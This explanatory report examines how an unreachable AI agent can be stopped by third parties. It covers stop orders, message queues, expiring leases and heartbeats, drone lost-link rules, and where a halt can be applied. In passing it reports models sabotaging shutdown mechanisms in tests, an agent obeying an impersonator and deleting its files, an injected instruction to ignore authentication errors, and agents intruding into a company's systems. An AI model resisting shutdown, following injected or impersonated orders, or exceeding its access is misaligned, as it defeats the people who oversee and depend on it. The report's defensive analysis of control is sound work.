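# Proxy override for offline AI agents: who may stop an agent that cannot be reached directly

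## What is a proxy override, and when does an agent need one?

A proxy override is an order to stop or restrict an AI agent, given or carried out by someone other than the agent's owner because the owner cannot reach the agent in time. AI agents now buy goods, move money and hand work to one another with nobody watching. The computers they run on go to sleep, networks fail and owners board planes, so an agent's mistake can keep having effects while the person responsible for it cannot step in. Engineers know how to stop a program they control, but no law or technical standard settles who else may stop it when they cannot.

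### Agents, owners and stop orders

An *agent* is a program built around an AI model that takes actions through tools and services with little human supervision. The research institute Data & Society (2026) describes agents that turn a user's broad goal into a plan, then carry it out by navigating websites, running code, editing files and calling other software. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their direct access to tools, which lets them take actions that a chatbot would only describe.

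The model and the program around it are separate and often belong to different companies. The *model provider* is the company that runs the model the agent's program calls. When a user asks a model to send an email, the model only produces a request, and a program that controls the email account sends the email. Perez draws this distinction because it affects how an agent can be stopped. Someone who controls the program's accounts and connections can keep anything the model produces from having an effect.

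The *owner* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who normally controls it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a set of agents, uses the word in much the same way. Each agent had an owner, its primary human operator, and other people could write to it as well. The owner need not own the model or the machine. A small firm can own an agent whose model runs in a data centre on another continent.

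A *stop order* is an instruction to halt an agent or narrow what it may do. *The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026), a proposal posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, distinguishes three degrees of halting. Suspending an agent preserves its state so that it can resume later. Terminating it ends the session and either rolls back unsettled transactions or flags them as interrupted. A full halt ends everything at once with no orderly shutdown. Narrowing can be much milder, such as withdrawing the right to make payments while the agent continues to answer email.

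Normally an agent's owner gives the order to stop it. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) proposes that each agent have a publicly named human owner with an absolute right to pause or disable it. That would settle who decides, as long as the owner can be found and can get a message to the agent. A proxy override is for when either condition fails, and the third party who gives or carries it out is the *proxy*.

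### The importer's agent

In an invented example, an importer uses a purchasing agent to order stock. The agent's program runs on a branch-office server that sleeps outside working hours and wakes at 06:00 on Monday. The program calls a model run by an AI lab, the model provider. It pays suppliers with a token from the importer's bank, a digital credential that the bank accepts as permission to pay. Earlier in the week, the agent handed the job of arranging transport to a freight firm's agent, which runs on the firm's own machines.

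On Friday night a supplier notices that the importer's orders have come in twice. The supplier writes to the agent and gets no answer, because the server is in sleep mode. The owner, who runs the importing firm, is on a flight.

The agent is idle at that moment, but the trouble continues. The bank holds payments that the agent submitted before the server went to sleep, and it will send them on schedule. The freight firm's agent may keep booking space for goods that nobody wants. On Monday at 06:00 the program will start again and, if nobody has fixed the fault, may place the same orders a third time. So there are at least two deadlines, the bank's payment run and Monday morning, and a person who can meet one may be unable to meet the other.

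This is why the usual idea of an off switch helps so little. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on how easy a local cutoff can be: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer is right about a system whose effects all come from one machine, but the importer's server is already effectively unplugged. Perez adds that a stop at one place may leave the activity running elsewhere, and that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, each of which somebody has to close.

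### Four situations that look alike from outside

The supplier knows only that nobody replies. Four quite different conditions could produce that silence, and they call for different remedies.

The agent may be asleep or disconnected. Chapman (2026), in *Offline Delivery and Reachability for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, gives ordinary reasons for this: devices sleep, companies run cheaper services only part of the time, and operators suspend agents outside business hours. This is the mildest of the four conditions because a sleeping agent starts nothing new, but a stop order sent to it either waits in a queue or fails. Any harm in the meantime comes from what the agent started before it went to sleep.

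The agent may also be running while its control channel is down. The control channel carries instructions to the agent, and it can be separate from the path the agent uses to do its work. Howlett deliberately separates the two, putting ordinary inputs and outputs on one "plane" and emergency stops on another that AI processes cannot touch. This protects the stop mechanism from the agent, but it also means that one path can fail while the other keeps working. Suppose that on Monday at 07:00 the server is up and the agent is buying, but the remote-access service the owner uses to instruct it has crashed. The owner is awake and knows what is wrong but can do nothing, and the agent may place another order at any minute. For the supplier, the sign that the agent is still running is that new orders keep arriving.

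In the third condition, the agent can receive orders, but its owner is absent and sends none. Even if the branch office had left its server on all night, the owner would still have been on a plane. Several IETF proposals address a related problem, in which an agent needs a human's decision before it continues. Sato (2026) proposes a "human escalation mechanism" enforced by a component outside the agent, so that the agent cannot opt out. *CHEQ*, another proposal, has a human confirm an agent's planned actions before they take effect. This might have caught the duplicate orders on Friday afternoon if the owner had noticed that they were duplicates, but it would not stop a payment already with the bank. Both designs are also unsuited to an override because they consult the human when the agent proposes an action, whereas here the supplier has spotted a fault that the agent has not.

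Finally, an outsider may see what an agent does but be unable to find out who owns it. Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, argues that existing identity systems can confirm which piece of software is acting but give no durable link to the human who authorised it. Those systems also can't distinguish an authorised agent from an unauthorised copy. The supplier may still be able to identify the owner, because a purchase order usually carries a company's name. The freight firm's other customers may have much less information, because they are dealing with an agent that is acting for another agent. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing that the agents responsible were OpenAI's.

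These conditions can overlap, and fixing one may make another worse. On Friday night the importer's agent is asleep and its owner is absent. If a technician woke the server remotely, a faulty agent would be running with a live bank token, and there would still be nobody with the authority to instruct it. Leaving it asleep and going to the bank would probably be wiser.

### Why a disobedient agent is a different problem

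Much of the research on stopping AI, which Perez reviews at length, concerns systems that receive a stop order and work around it. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models in artificial scenarios. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and certain models did so in up to 97 percent of runs. In a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless-looking situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was roughly 16 percent, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour it covered. That rate is not negligible, but staged tests are weak evidence of how often deployed agents resist.

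An unreachable agent may have no such tendency. The importer's agent might stop as soon as its owner told it to, but its owner cannot reach it. Training it to be more obedient would not help on Friday night. The open questions there are whether an order can reach the agent and whether the sender has the right to give it.

The more immediate danger is that an agent will obey too readily. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. Any agent that accepts stop orders from a proxy is vulnerable to this kind of trick, especially when its owner is away and can't contradict the impostor.

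The two problems share some tools. Revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection acts on the program and the services around it, so it works even if the agent is uncooperative or not running. A company that has put its controls outside the agent to prepare for a defiant one has therefore partly prepared for one that cannot be reached, but it still needs to decide who may use those controls when the owner is away.

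### Three roles for a third party

People speak loosely of someone else "stopping the agent", and the phrase covers three roles that need different justifications.

A third party may pass on the owner's order. Suppose the owner had phoned a colleague just before boarding, and the colleague then drove to the branch office to enter the instruction by hand. The colleague is only relaying the owner's decision, so the things to check are whether the order is genuine and whether it still fits what has happened since the owner gave it.

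A third party may instead decide in the owner's place. If the owner is already in the air when the supplier calls, somebody at the importing firm might decide on their own judgement to order the agent to stop buying. That person needs authority as well as a genuine message, and the authority must come from an earlier grant by the owner, a contract or the law. Howlett's protocol arranges authority in a declared chain, which might run from a government through a company and a division down to a single session. An authority may stop any agent beneath it in the chain, and "No entity may issue a stop command targeting nodes outside its governed path." Under that rule the importing firm could stop its own agent, and so could a regulator placed above the firm, but the supplier who found the fault could not. Howlett leaves the question of who belongs at the top of the chain to human government, outside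 the protocol. This gap is an old concern in the field. Perez cites a warning by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain that agents may end up like space junk unless some framework specifies "under what authority to turn them off".

The remaining role is to cut off the agent's access without contacting the agent. The bank can refuse the token, and the lab can stop answering calls from the importer's program. Neither has to reach the sleeping server, so this is often the only role anyone can fill over a weekend, but its effect is limited. The lab's refusal would probably stop the agent from planning new purchases on Monday, but it would not recall a payment. The bank might hold the payments but could do nothing about the freight bookings. The freight firm controls only its own agent. Perez finds the same division in agentic systems generally, where the developer, the company that deploys the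 system and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop only part of it.

The freight firm is in the most awkward position. It did not make the mistake, its agent is working as it should, and it has a customer's instruction to carry out. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another IETF proposal, lists the questions such a firm faces when an agent from elsewhere makes a request: which program is acting, what authority it holds, who delegated that authority and through how many intermediaries, and for which human it ultimately acts. These questions are hard to answer without contacting the organisation where the request began, and on Friday night nobody there would pick up the phone.

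The same act can belong to different roles, depending on who decided on it. If the bank blocks the token because the owner asked it to before take-off, it is carrying out the owner's decision, but if it does so because the supplier rang and the duplicates looked suspicious, the decision is its own. The database change is identical, but the bank needs a different justification in each case and runs a different risk if the orders turn out to have been intentional.

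### How far the standards bodies have got

The most direct statement of the gap at the IETF is *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, July 2026), which covers agents that manage telecommunications networks. Wu and colleagues come from companies that build or run such networks, including Huawei, Cisco and Telefónica. They define "intervention and control" as mechanisms that let an operator observe, constrain, correct and terminate an agent at any point and for any reason, however autonomous it is.

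They find that operators mostly borrow tools made for other software. An operator can kill the agent's process, revoke the key it uses to call a service, suspend its account or block its network traffic. All of these can work, but killing a process saves no record of the agent's progress, allows no graceful recovery and cannot target one kind of action. Some toolkits for building agents offer gentler controls. LangGraph, for example, can pause an agent, wait for a person's guidance and then resume. But the developer has to write that pause into the agent's own code, and people outside the toolkit have no interface for using it.

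The first item on Wu and colleagues' list of what intervention lacks is a standard external interface through which "an authorized authority outside the framework or outside the agent application" could signal an intervention and receive a guaranteed response. A proxy needs something very similar. But Wu and colleagues do not say who the authorised authority is or how anyone becomes authorised. They also do not discuss offline agents. A response can be guaranteed only if something is running to give it, so the importer's server could not have guaranteed one on Friday night. They also ask for finer steps between running and not running, such as restricting an agent's scope or rolling back its work, and they leave the choice of protocol until engineers have agreed on the requirements.

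Chapman's messaging rules come closest to covering the sleeping server. An agent that wakes and finds a message waiting must check that it is authentic and still in date, and must not make a payment or take another irreversible step merely because the message was there. Chapman leaves the human side open: "Owner or policy confirmation remains out of band to this profile." "Out of band" means that the parties must arrange it by some other route. Chapman is writing about messages in general, not stop orders, so this is not a ruling on overrides. A rule on overrides would have to fill this gap, because an agent that wakes to a stop order from a stranger needs to know whose confirmation counts.

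All these IETF documents are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals that anyone may post. Posting one does not mean that the IETF agrees with it. Larsson (2026), for example, states in *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* that the draft is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted. The standard notice in each draft describes it as a working document, valid for at most six months, which others should cite only as work in progress. Many drafts lapse. *CHEQ* has expired, and Beyer's April text carried an expiry date of 3 October 2026.

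The IETF has been deciding which parts of the subject to take on. In February, Yao (2026) reported in *AI Agent Protocol, A2A, MCP* that side meetings had taken place and that a session had been approved to seek consensus on the scope of the work. In July, *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocol* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) was still setting out, as its title indicates, what an agent protocol would be for and what it would have to do. A bank, a lab or a freight firm may follow any of these drafts or ignore them all, so what a proxy could do for the importer on Friday night depends on the systems those companies already run.

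## What happens to a stop order that cannot be delivered?

There are two ways to handle a stop order that cannot reach the agent. A messaging service can hold the order until the agent wakes, or the owner can arrange beforehand for the agent's permission to act to expire unless someone keeps renewing it. Holding the order is easy to add to systems that already pass messages, but the order has no effect until the agent reads it. Expiring permission works without a stop order reaching the agent, but it will sometimes halt an agent that has done nothing wrong.

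### Holding the order until the agent wakes

Chapman's draft on offline delivery describes the holding approach in detail. Chapman posted it as an experimental proposal on 1 August 2026, and it expires on 2 February 2027. It has one working implementation, an agent backend called Atom. Under the draft, whoever runs an agent must declare one of four reachability modes, which determines what happens to a message that arrives when the agent cannot be reached.

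| Mode | When the agent takes messages | A stop order sent at any other time |
|---|---|---|
| AlwaysAvailable | At all times | Chapman requires no queue, so an order sent during a crash may have nowhere to wait |
| SessionOnly | While a session is open | The service must not store it for automatic delivery later |
| PeriodicallyAvailable | During a published window | The service may store it |
| UnavailableStoreForward | Not at present | The service may store it, within limits |

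The importer's server, which wakes at 06:00 on Monday, fits PeriodicallyAvailable. The draft makes storage optional even in that case, so an operator could comply with it and still have no place to hold a stop order until the server wakes. SessionOnly is worse for a proxy, because someone who finds a fault between sessions has to keep trying until the owner opens the next session.

A machine in sleep mode cannot report that it is asleep, so another machine has to answer for it. Suppose the importer adds a small gateway that never sleeps, and the supplier sends a stop order at 22:00 on Friday. If the gateway stores the order, it must answer with a refusal labelled `agent_asleep` and confirm that the message is in the queue. It should also give the number of seconds until the agent next takes messages, here 201,600. Under Chapman's rules, the gateway may not claim to have stored a message unless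 it has. The supplier then knows that the agent is asleep and when it will wake.

The refusal carries the web status code 503, "service unavailable", even though the gateway has accepted the message. A program that checks only the code will treat the delivery as failed and send the order again, and each copy may take up another place in the queue. The confirmation shows only that the message was stored, so the supplier still doesn't know whether the agent will obey.

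A sleeping agent's mailbox is an easy target for spam, so Chapman requires limits on the number of messages, their total size and the number waiting from any one sender. Chapman suggests limits of 500 messages, 2 mebibytes (about 2.1 million bytes) and 50 messages per sender, with each message expiring after seven days. The service must count messages by the sender's verified identity, since anyone can put a false name in a message. When the queue is full, the service must return `asleep_queue_full`, so that nobody thinks a rejected message was stored.

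When the agent wakes, its software must check that each message is authentic, unexpired, and not one it has already handled before acting on it. It checks expiry against the current time, because an order that was valid on Friday may have expired by Monday. The software discards any message that fails these checks so that it cannot block those behind it.

### A stop order in a crowded queue

These rules are reasonable for ordinary mail, but they give a stop order no special treatment. Ten senders with 50 messages each fill all 500 places, and the gateway then rejects the stop order. The senders need not be attackers: if the importer's agent had sent duplicate orders to a dozen suppliers, their questions about the duplicates could crowd out the stop order.

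One sender may be able to fill the storage, because the draft limits how many messages each sender can leave but does not separately limit their total size. Fifty messages of about 42 kilobytes each use up the 2 mebibytes, and the service must then refuse messages from everyone else.

An order lost to expiry is harder to notice. If the importer closes for two weeks over Christmas and a supplier sends a stop order on the first evening, the order expires after seven days, and an agent that wakes on day eight or later never sees it. The supplier has done everything correctly and may believe the matter is settled. A crash can also lose an order. In the delivery method Chapman describes as the reference, the service removes a message from the queue before the agent has permanently recorded it, so a failure between those two steps destroys the order. Chapman also allows a service to keep the message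 until the agent has recorded it. This is better for stop orders because halting an agent twice does little damage, while missing the order may do a lot.

A service could reserve space for stop orders, deliver them first and keep them until someone with authority clears them. This is difficult because Chapman lets a service store encrypted messages without opening them, so the service could not tell which ones are stop orders. Stop orders would need a label outside the encryption, and the service would have to check that the sender has the right to use it. Otherwise, spammers would use the label to get priority for their own messages.

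GopherHole's *Offline Delivery*, the documentation for a commercial agent-messaging service, lists the same defaults of 500 messages per agent and 50 per sender, which suggests these limits are realistic. The service delivers a backlog at ten messages a second, so a full queue takes 50 seconds to empty. If it delivers messages in order of arrival, an agent could spend most of that time acting on the 499 messages ahead of a stop order. GopherHole also lets agents set their own queue size and expiry time, so a badly behaved agent could shrink its queue until no stop order fits.

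### What the agent must do first on waking

At 06:00 on Monday the importer's program has two sources of work, its messages and its own schedule. Chapman's rules cover only the messages, so they don't prevent the program from running its scheduled purchases first. If it does, it will send the third set of duplicate orders before it reads the stop order.

An offline agent is safest if it restarts without the power to act. It starts with no valid payment token, fetches any stop orders and checks them, and only then requests a token and opens its schedule. If it cannot reach its mailbox, it should stay idle, because a stop order may be waiting there. A carelessly written program will treat a failed check as if it had found no orders.

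Some systems already have a suitable place for this check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal controls into agent software, describes OpenShell, a program from the chip company NVIDIA that runs agents inside a closed environment. When an operator restarts that environment, OpenShell issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones. Because the agent cannot reuse its old credentials, the issuer could check for a stop order before handing over the new ones.

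A single check at 06:00 misses an order that arrives at 06:02. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) takes the strictest position. It lets agents plan and compute with old information, but nothing they produce takes effect until a central authority has verified it against the current rules. If the authority is unreachable, work pauses. The paper argues that letting agents continue on a stored permission "trades a visible outage for silent institutional divergence", meaning that the agent carries on under rules the institution has already changed, and nobody notices. The drawback of the strict approach is that every action depends on a working connection. Most practical designs compromise by letting the agent rely on a stored permission for a short, fixed time.

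### Leases, heartbeats and watchdogs

Computer scientists call this compromise a *lease*, a permission that lapses after a fixed time unless someone renews it. Gray and Cheriton developed the idea at Stanford in *Leases* (1989) for workstations that kept local copies of files from a central server. The server needed a way to change a file without leaving old copies in use.

In their scheme, a workstation that fetches a file also receives a lease of, say, ten seconds. During that time it can use its copy without checking with the server again, and the server will not change the file without the workstation's approval. When someone wants to change the file, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits until that lease runs out and then makes the change without having to reach it.

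Gray and Cheriton found both extremes of lease length in successive versions of the Andrew file system. The prototype in effect used a lease of zero length, checking before every use, and its server became overloaded as the system grew. The later version in effect used an endless lease and relied on the server to announce changes. A workstation that lost contact could therefore keep using out-of-date files, and it checked in only every ten minutes to limit the damage. For the file traffic Gray and Cheriton measured, a ten-second lease needed a tenth as much checking as asking before every use, and it kept the server's total load within five percent of what an endless lease would give.

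For an agent, the lease covers a permission, such as the right to make payments. The proxy has to reach whoever renews the lease and persuade them to refuse, but no longer has to reach the agent itself. Gray and Cheriton relied on the workstation to stop using its copy when the lease expired. A faulty agent may not stop, so the receiving service, the system where the agent's request takes effect, has to check the expiry time itself. In the importer's case, that service is the bank.

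Leases are often used alongside heartbeats and watchdog timers. A *heartbeat* is a short signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A *watchdog timer* halts or resets a machine unless something restarts its countdown in time. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) applies the watchdog idea to agents. In its design, a component on the agent's machine blocks all the agent's outgoing actions if the machine goes too long without reaching the authority that vouches for it. The block lasts until contact returns.

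This kind of watchdog would help the importer on Monday at 07:00, when the agent is buying and the owner's remote access has crashed. It would not help on Friday night, because it runs on the sleeping server. An expiry check at the bank works in both cases.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) combines leases and heartbeats for groups of agents in which one parent directs many helpers. The parent signs a new heartbeat every ten seconds. Each helper must attach a heartbeat to every request, and the receiving service refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old. The service needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key to check this, so the check works even when the service has lost its connection to everything else. When an operator shuts the parent down, the heartbeats stop and all the helpers lose their access without anyone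 contacting them.

Deochake tested this with five agents running on GPT-4o-mini. After the parent was gone, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made another 175 tool calls in 45 seconds, and their tokens were still valid for almost an hour. Agents under the heartbeat scheme made 48 calls in the first 12 seconds and none afterwards. In another test, an agent received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. It tried to, but the service refused every call. So the method works even when an agent does not cooperate, but 48 calls are enough to do real damage if each one is a payment.

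A heartbeat proves that a machine is running and has a key, but not that a person is paying attention. Deochake says someone or something else must detect the fault and shut the parent down. If the importer's office server renews the lease automatically, the agent keeps its permission while nobody is supervising it. If the owner has to renew it by phone, the agent halts whenever the owner boards a plane. Deochake allows a parent to prepare heartbeats in advance for a planned absence, but advises keeping the supply to a small multiple of the 30-second limit, since ten hours of prepared heartbeats amount to a ten-hour lease.

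Deochake puts the usual life of an access token at 15 to 60 minutes, far longer than 30 seconds. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, finds that agents typically hold longer-lived tokens than human users do, because their tasks can run for hours or days. Newer designs separate an agent's identity from its current permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a stable identity record combined with short-lived, narrow permissions, and gives each agent one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired.

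The suspended state is a good place to record a stop order because a suspension stays on the record until someone lifts it, while a message in a mailbox can expire or be missed among other messages. If the lease issuer checks the record before each renewal, an agent that wakes on day eight still has no permission to act.

Helpers' authority needs to expire too, or the freight firm's agent could carry on after the importer's agent had lapsed. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a system in which a person signs an expiring mandate with a passkey, a login credential stored on a device, and the agent receives short-lived tokens under that mandate. When an agent delegates work, the helper's mandate may not outlast the delegating agent's. If the freight firm had adopted the same system, its agent would lose its authority no later than the importer's agent did.

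### How long a stop can take

A lease puts a limit on the delay before a stop is complete, but that limit has more parts than the length of the lease. Let *R* be the time left on the lease when the issuer refuses to renew it, *ε* the largest error in the clock that checks the expiry, and *A* the longest time that work already accepted elsewhere can take to have its effect. The longest delay *D* then satisfies

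*D* ≤ *R* + *ε* + *A*.

The remaining lease is the part a designer controls, and it is ten minutes for a ten-minute lease that has just been renewed. In Deochake's setup, the equivalent is 40 seconds (the 30-second age limit plus the ten-second gap between heartbeats), and the longest measured delay was 39.2 seconds.

Clock error delays a stop only when the clock runs slow. Gray and Cheriton point out that a leaseholder with a slow clock keeps using a lease after it has ended, while one with a fast clock only renews too early. Deochake found the same at the receiving service, where a clock running 30 seconds behind stretched the 40-second delay to 70 seconds and a clock running ahead caused wrongful refusals.

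A lease can last too long if the computer running the agent goes to sleep. Suppose the importer's agent renews a one-hour lease at 17:50 on Friday and the server goes to sleep at 18:00. If the program counts the lease with a timer that pauses during sleep, the timer will still show 50 minutes left when the server wakes on Monday. The program can avoid this by checking the actual date and time, or the bank can do the check instead.

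Work that other systems have already accepted is often the largest part of the delay, and no lease can shorten it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with a provider. Its controller cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program exit, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a binding commitment. In their tests, an effect scheduled earlier went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority. The effect failed when the receiving service also applied a fence, a rule that refuses anything arriving later under the withdrawn permission.

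In the importer's case, most of the delay could come from the bank's payment schedule. Suppose the agent renews a ten-minute lease at 16:00 on Friday, and a colleague of the owner has the next renewal refused at 16:03. The lease has seven minutes left, and the bank's clock may be off by about a second. But the bank doesn't send accepted payments until 09:00 on Monday, so the last one could leave almost 65 hours after the refusal. Deochake's bound leaves out the wait for the bank because it measures when an agent can last prove its authority. That is sensible to measure, but it can be much earlier than the agent's last effect.

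It may also be better to limit a lease by number of calls than by minutes. Parakhin (2026) observes in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that the harm an agent can do under a lease is its speed multiplied by the length of the lease. In a simulation, an agent making 100 calls per unit of time under a lease of 60 units made 6,000 unauthorised calls after its authority ended. When the permission covered 50 calls instead of a period of time, the agent made 50, and a faster agent would only have used them up sooner.

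A count has the opposite weakness, because an agent that places one order a week could keep using a 50-order permission for nearly a year. The importer would do better with both limits, say ten minutes or three orders, whichever comes first. Parakhin's cap also applies to each permission separately, so an agent with several permissions, or several helpers, can exceed 50 calls in total.

### Choosing the length of a lease

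A short lease stops a bad agent quickly, but it also halts a good agent whenever the connection to the issuer fails for too long. As Deochake notes, a lost connection looks exactly like a revocation to the receiving service.

Suppose outages last five minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, so an outage is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has lasted. The chance that it outlasts a lease with *L* minutes remaining is e^(−*L*/5). For a freshly renewed ten-minute lease, this is e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. For a 60-minute lease, it is e^(−12), or about one in 163,000. The 60-minute lease almost never halts the agent wrongly, but it lets a bad agent run six times as long.

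These figures are for the best case, in which the agent renewed its lease just before the connection failed. If the agent renews only when a lease is about to expire, an outage will on average begin halfway through the lease.

| Length of lease | Wrongful halts if just renewed | If the agent renews at half-time | If the agent renews only at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 36.8% | 47.7% | 63.2% |
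| 10 minutes | 13.5% | 23.3% | 43.2% |
| 30 minutes | 0.25% | 1.6% | 16.6% |
| 60 minutes | 0.0006% | 0.04% | 8.3% |

*Share of outages that halt a good agent, for exponentially distributed outages averaging five minutes. The last two columns assume that an outage is equally likely to begin at any point between renewals.*

How often the agent renews its lease can therefore matter as much as the lease's length. A 30-minute lease that the agent renews halfway through causes fewer wrongful halts than a 60-minute lease that it renews at the last moment, and it stops a bad agent in half the time. More frequent renewal adds traffic to the issuer, but the increase is small for one agent.

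The best length depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose an agent that renews constantly suffers *a* outages a month, each wrongful halt costs *H*, *f* faults a month need a stop, and each fault costs *c* per minute until the lease ends. With outages averaging *m* minutes, the expected monthly cost is *aH*e^(−*L*/*m*) + *fcL*, which is lowest when

*L* = *m* ln(*aH* / *mfc*).

Suppose an outage happens once a day, each wrongful halt costs $200, and a fault occurs once every ten months and costs $100 for every minute it continues. The best lease is about 24 minutes. If the fault costs $1,000 a minute, the best lease falls to about 12 minutes. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold increase in the fault's cost per minute only halves the lease here, so a rough guess at the costs is enough to choose between ten minutes and an hour.

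The assumption about outages is more doubtful. With one outage a day, a constantly renewed 60-minute lease would fail about once in 445 years under the model, which is implausible for a real network. Real outages probably include many short drops and a few very long failures, and a long failure would outlast any practical lease.

Deochake's figures on wrongful refusals call for the same caution. In a simulation that lost 10 percent of heartbeats, services refused only 0.15 percent of legitimate requests, because a helper had to miss four heartbeats in a row before being refused. The simulation treated each loss as independent, but during an outage every heartbeat is lost, about 30 in a row over five minutes. Under the exponential assumption, a 30-second limit would cut off a good agent in roughly nine outages out of ten.

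Gray and Cheriton could recommend ten-second leases because a workstation whose file lease lapsed had to send only one extra message, whereas a firm may lose a morning's work when an agent's lease lapses. The firm could limit that loss by setting different lease lengths for different actions. The importer's agent might have ten minutes for payments and a full day for reading email, so that a short outage would restrict what it can do without stopping it entirely.

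Expiring permission also lets an attacker force every agent in the affected area to halt by jamming the network or misdirecting traffic meant for the authority, as *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* acknowledges. Several independent routes to the authority would make this harder. The paper accepts the remaining risk even for medical monitoring and power grids, on the principle that doing nothing is better than acting under out-of-date rules. That principle is hard to defend when a system's inaction can kill someone.

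### Lost-link rules for drones

A drone in flight cannot simply halt when it loses its pilot's signal. Aviation deals with this by deciding in advance what the aircraft will do and telling the people around it. *UAS Lost Link* (2016), a US Federal Aviation Administration notice to air traffic controllers, defines a drone as having "lost link" if either of the two radio links between it and its pilot fails. Some drones then switch their transponder, the device that identifies them on radar, to the code 7400 and fly a pre-programmed route.

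CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a reference page for flight instructors, says the plan must include at least a route, points at which to circle, altitudes, communication procedures and places to end the flight if recovery is not feasible. Procedures differ between aircraft. Each plan is part of the flight's official authorisation, and controllers must have it at their desks in its simplest form, according to the notes in the controllers' manual, *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*.

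The controller is a third party who can see the aircraft but cannot steer it, much like the supplier watching the importer's agent. The FAA tells controllers who see code 7400 to look up the drone's plan and coordinate with others as necessary to help the drone carry it out. Controllers switch to emergency procedures only if the drone departs from its plan or something else goes wrong. This role is more limited than a proxy override and much easier to authorise, because regulators approved the drone's behaviour before it took off.

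Timing is part of the plan too. An FAA study of controllers suggested that they receive lost-link information within two minutes and that the drone make no turn for at least four minutes after they have its route, especially if they have no automated help. An agent could similarly announce that it has lost contact, then wait a little before doing anything unusual so that its counterparties have time to object.

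Even in aviation the rules are incomplete. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* reports that Britain has followed the US in using code 7400, but that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, has not yet adopted it worldwide. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the general US rule for drones flying beyond their pilot's sight was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

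Agents have no equivalent of code 7400 to show that one is still working after its owner has lost contact with it. Chapman's `agent_asleep` covers only an agent that is not taking messages. A lost-link plan for the importer's agent could include such a signal. After ten minutes without a renewal, the agent would stop placing new orders but keep answering suppliers, and it would say in every reply that nobody was supervising it. The bank and the freight firm would have copies of the plan, as controllers do.

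Unlike the importer's server, a drone is never supposed to lose its link, so code 7400 always deserves attention. The server goes to sleep every evening, and a bank that held payments each time would soon lose its customers. On Friday night, only the duplicate orders were unusual. Under a useful plan, the bank would therefore hold recent payments when a supplier reports a fault and the owner cannot be reached. The plan would also have to name the people whose reports the bank should accept.

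## Can an agent be stopped from the outside, without reaching it?

Outsiders can often keep an agent from starting new work, but stopping work it has already started is much harder. An agent needs a model to call, a machine to run on and services that accept its requests, and other companies usually control most of these. Each company can withdraw its part even when the agent is offline and the owner can't be reached. Work that the agent has already passed to someone else continues until whoever holds it stops it too.

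### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six sites where someone could halt a running agent. The list is not exhaustive, and its order is not a shutdown sequence.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What it leaves running or undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | The model produces no more output | Others may still carry out instructions the model has already issued |
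| The program's connections to tools and services | The company that deploys the agent | The program loses access to a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The server that runs the program | The deploying company or its cloud operator | The program stops | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The model answers no more requests | The program keeps running, with its earlier tool calls in progress |
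| The processors under the model | Chip maker or regulator | The model has nothing to run on | Today's export controls cover buying chips, so they cannot halt chips already in use |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment stops | Effects outside the building continue |

The importer's bank is at the other end of one of the connections in the second row, so it can refuse the payment token even when nobody at the firm can reach the server to remove it.

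The lab that runs the model can block the importer's account, which cuts off only the importer's program, or shut down its servers, which cuts off other customers too. Halts lower in the table are mostly broader still. Cutting the power to a data centre would be out of proportion to some duplicate orders, and Perez notes that it may also corrupt the logs that investigators need afterwards. Control through the processors is largely hypothetical for now. Perez cites proposals for chips that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation.

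Some systems can also be interrupted at other points. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated through a shared store of software components, which they had permission to read but not to change. Perez counts that channel as one such point, since closing it could have stopped the agents from working as a group.

None of these ways of stopping an agent undoes what it has already done outside its own environment. Perez calls this the "blind spot" of stopping. Messages stay sent, database changes stay in place, and pending orders and payments go ahead.

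How an owner sets up an agent also affects what people can do when it fails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 incidents and found that a person's ability to see, stop or undo a failure depended heavily on how much the agent did between points of human involvement. In one incident, Amazon's Kiro coding agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, and the people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent.

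### When one company holds the controls

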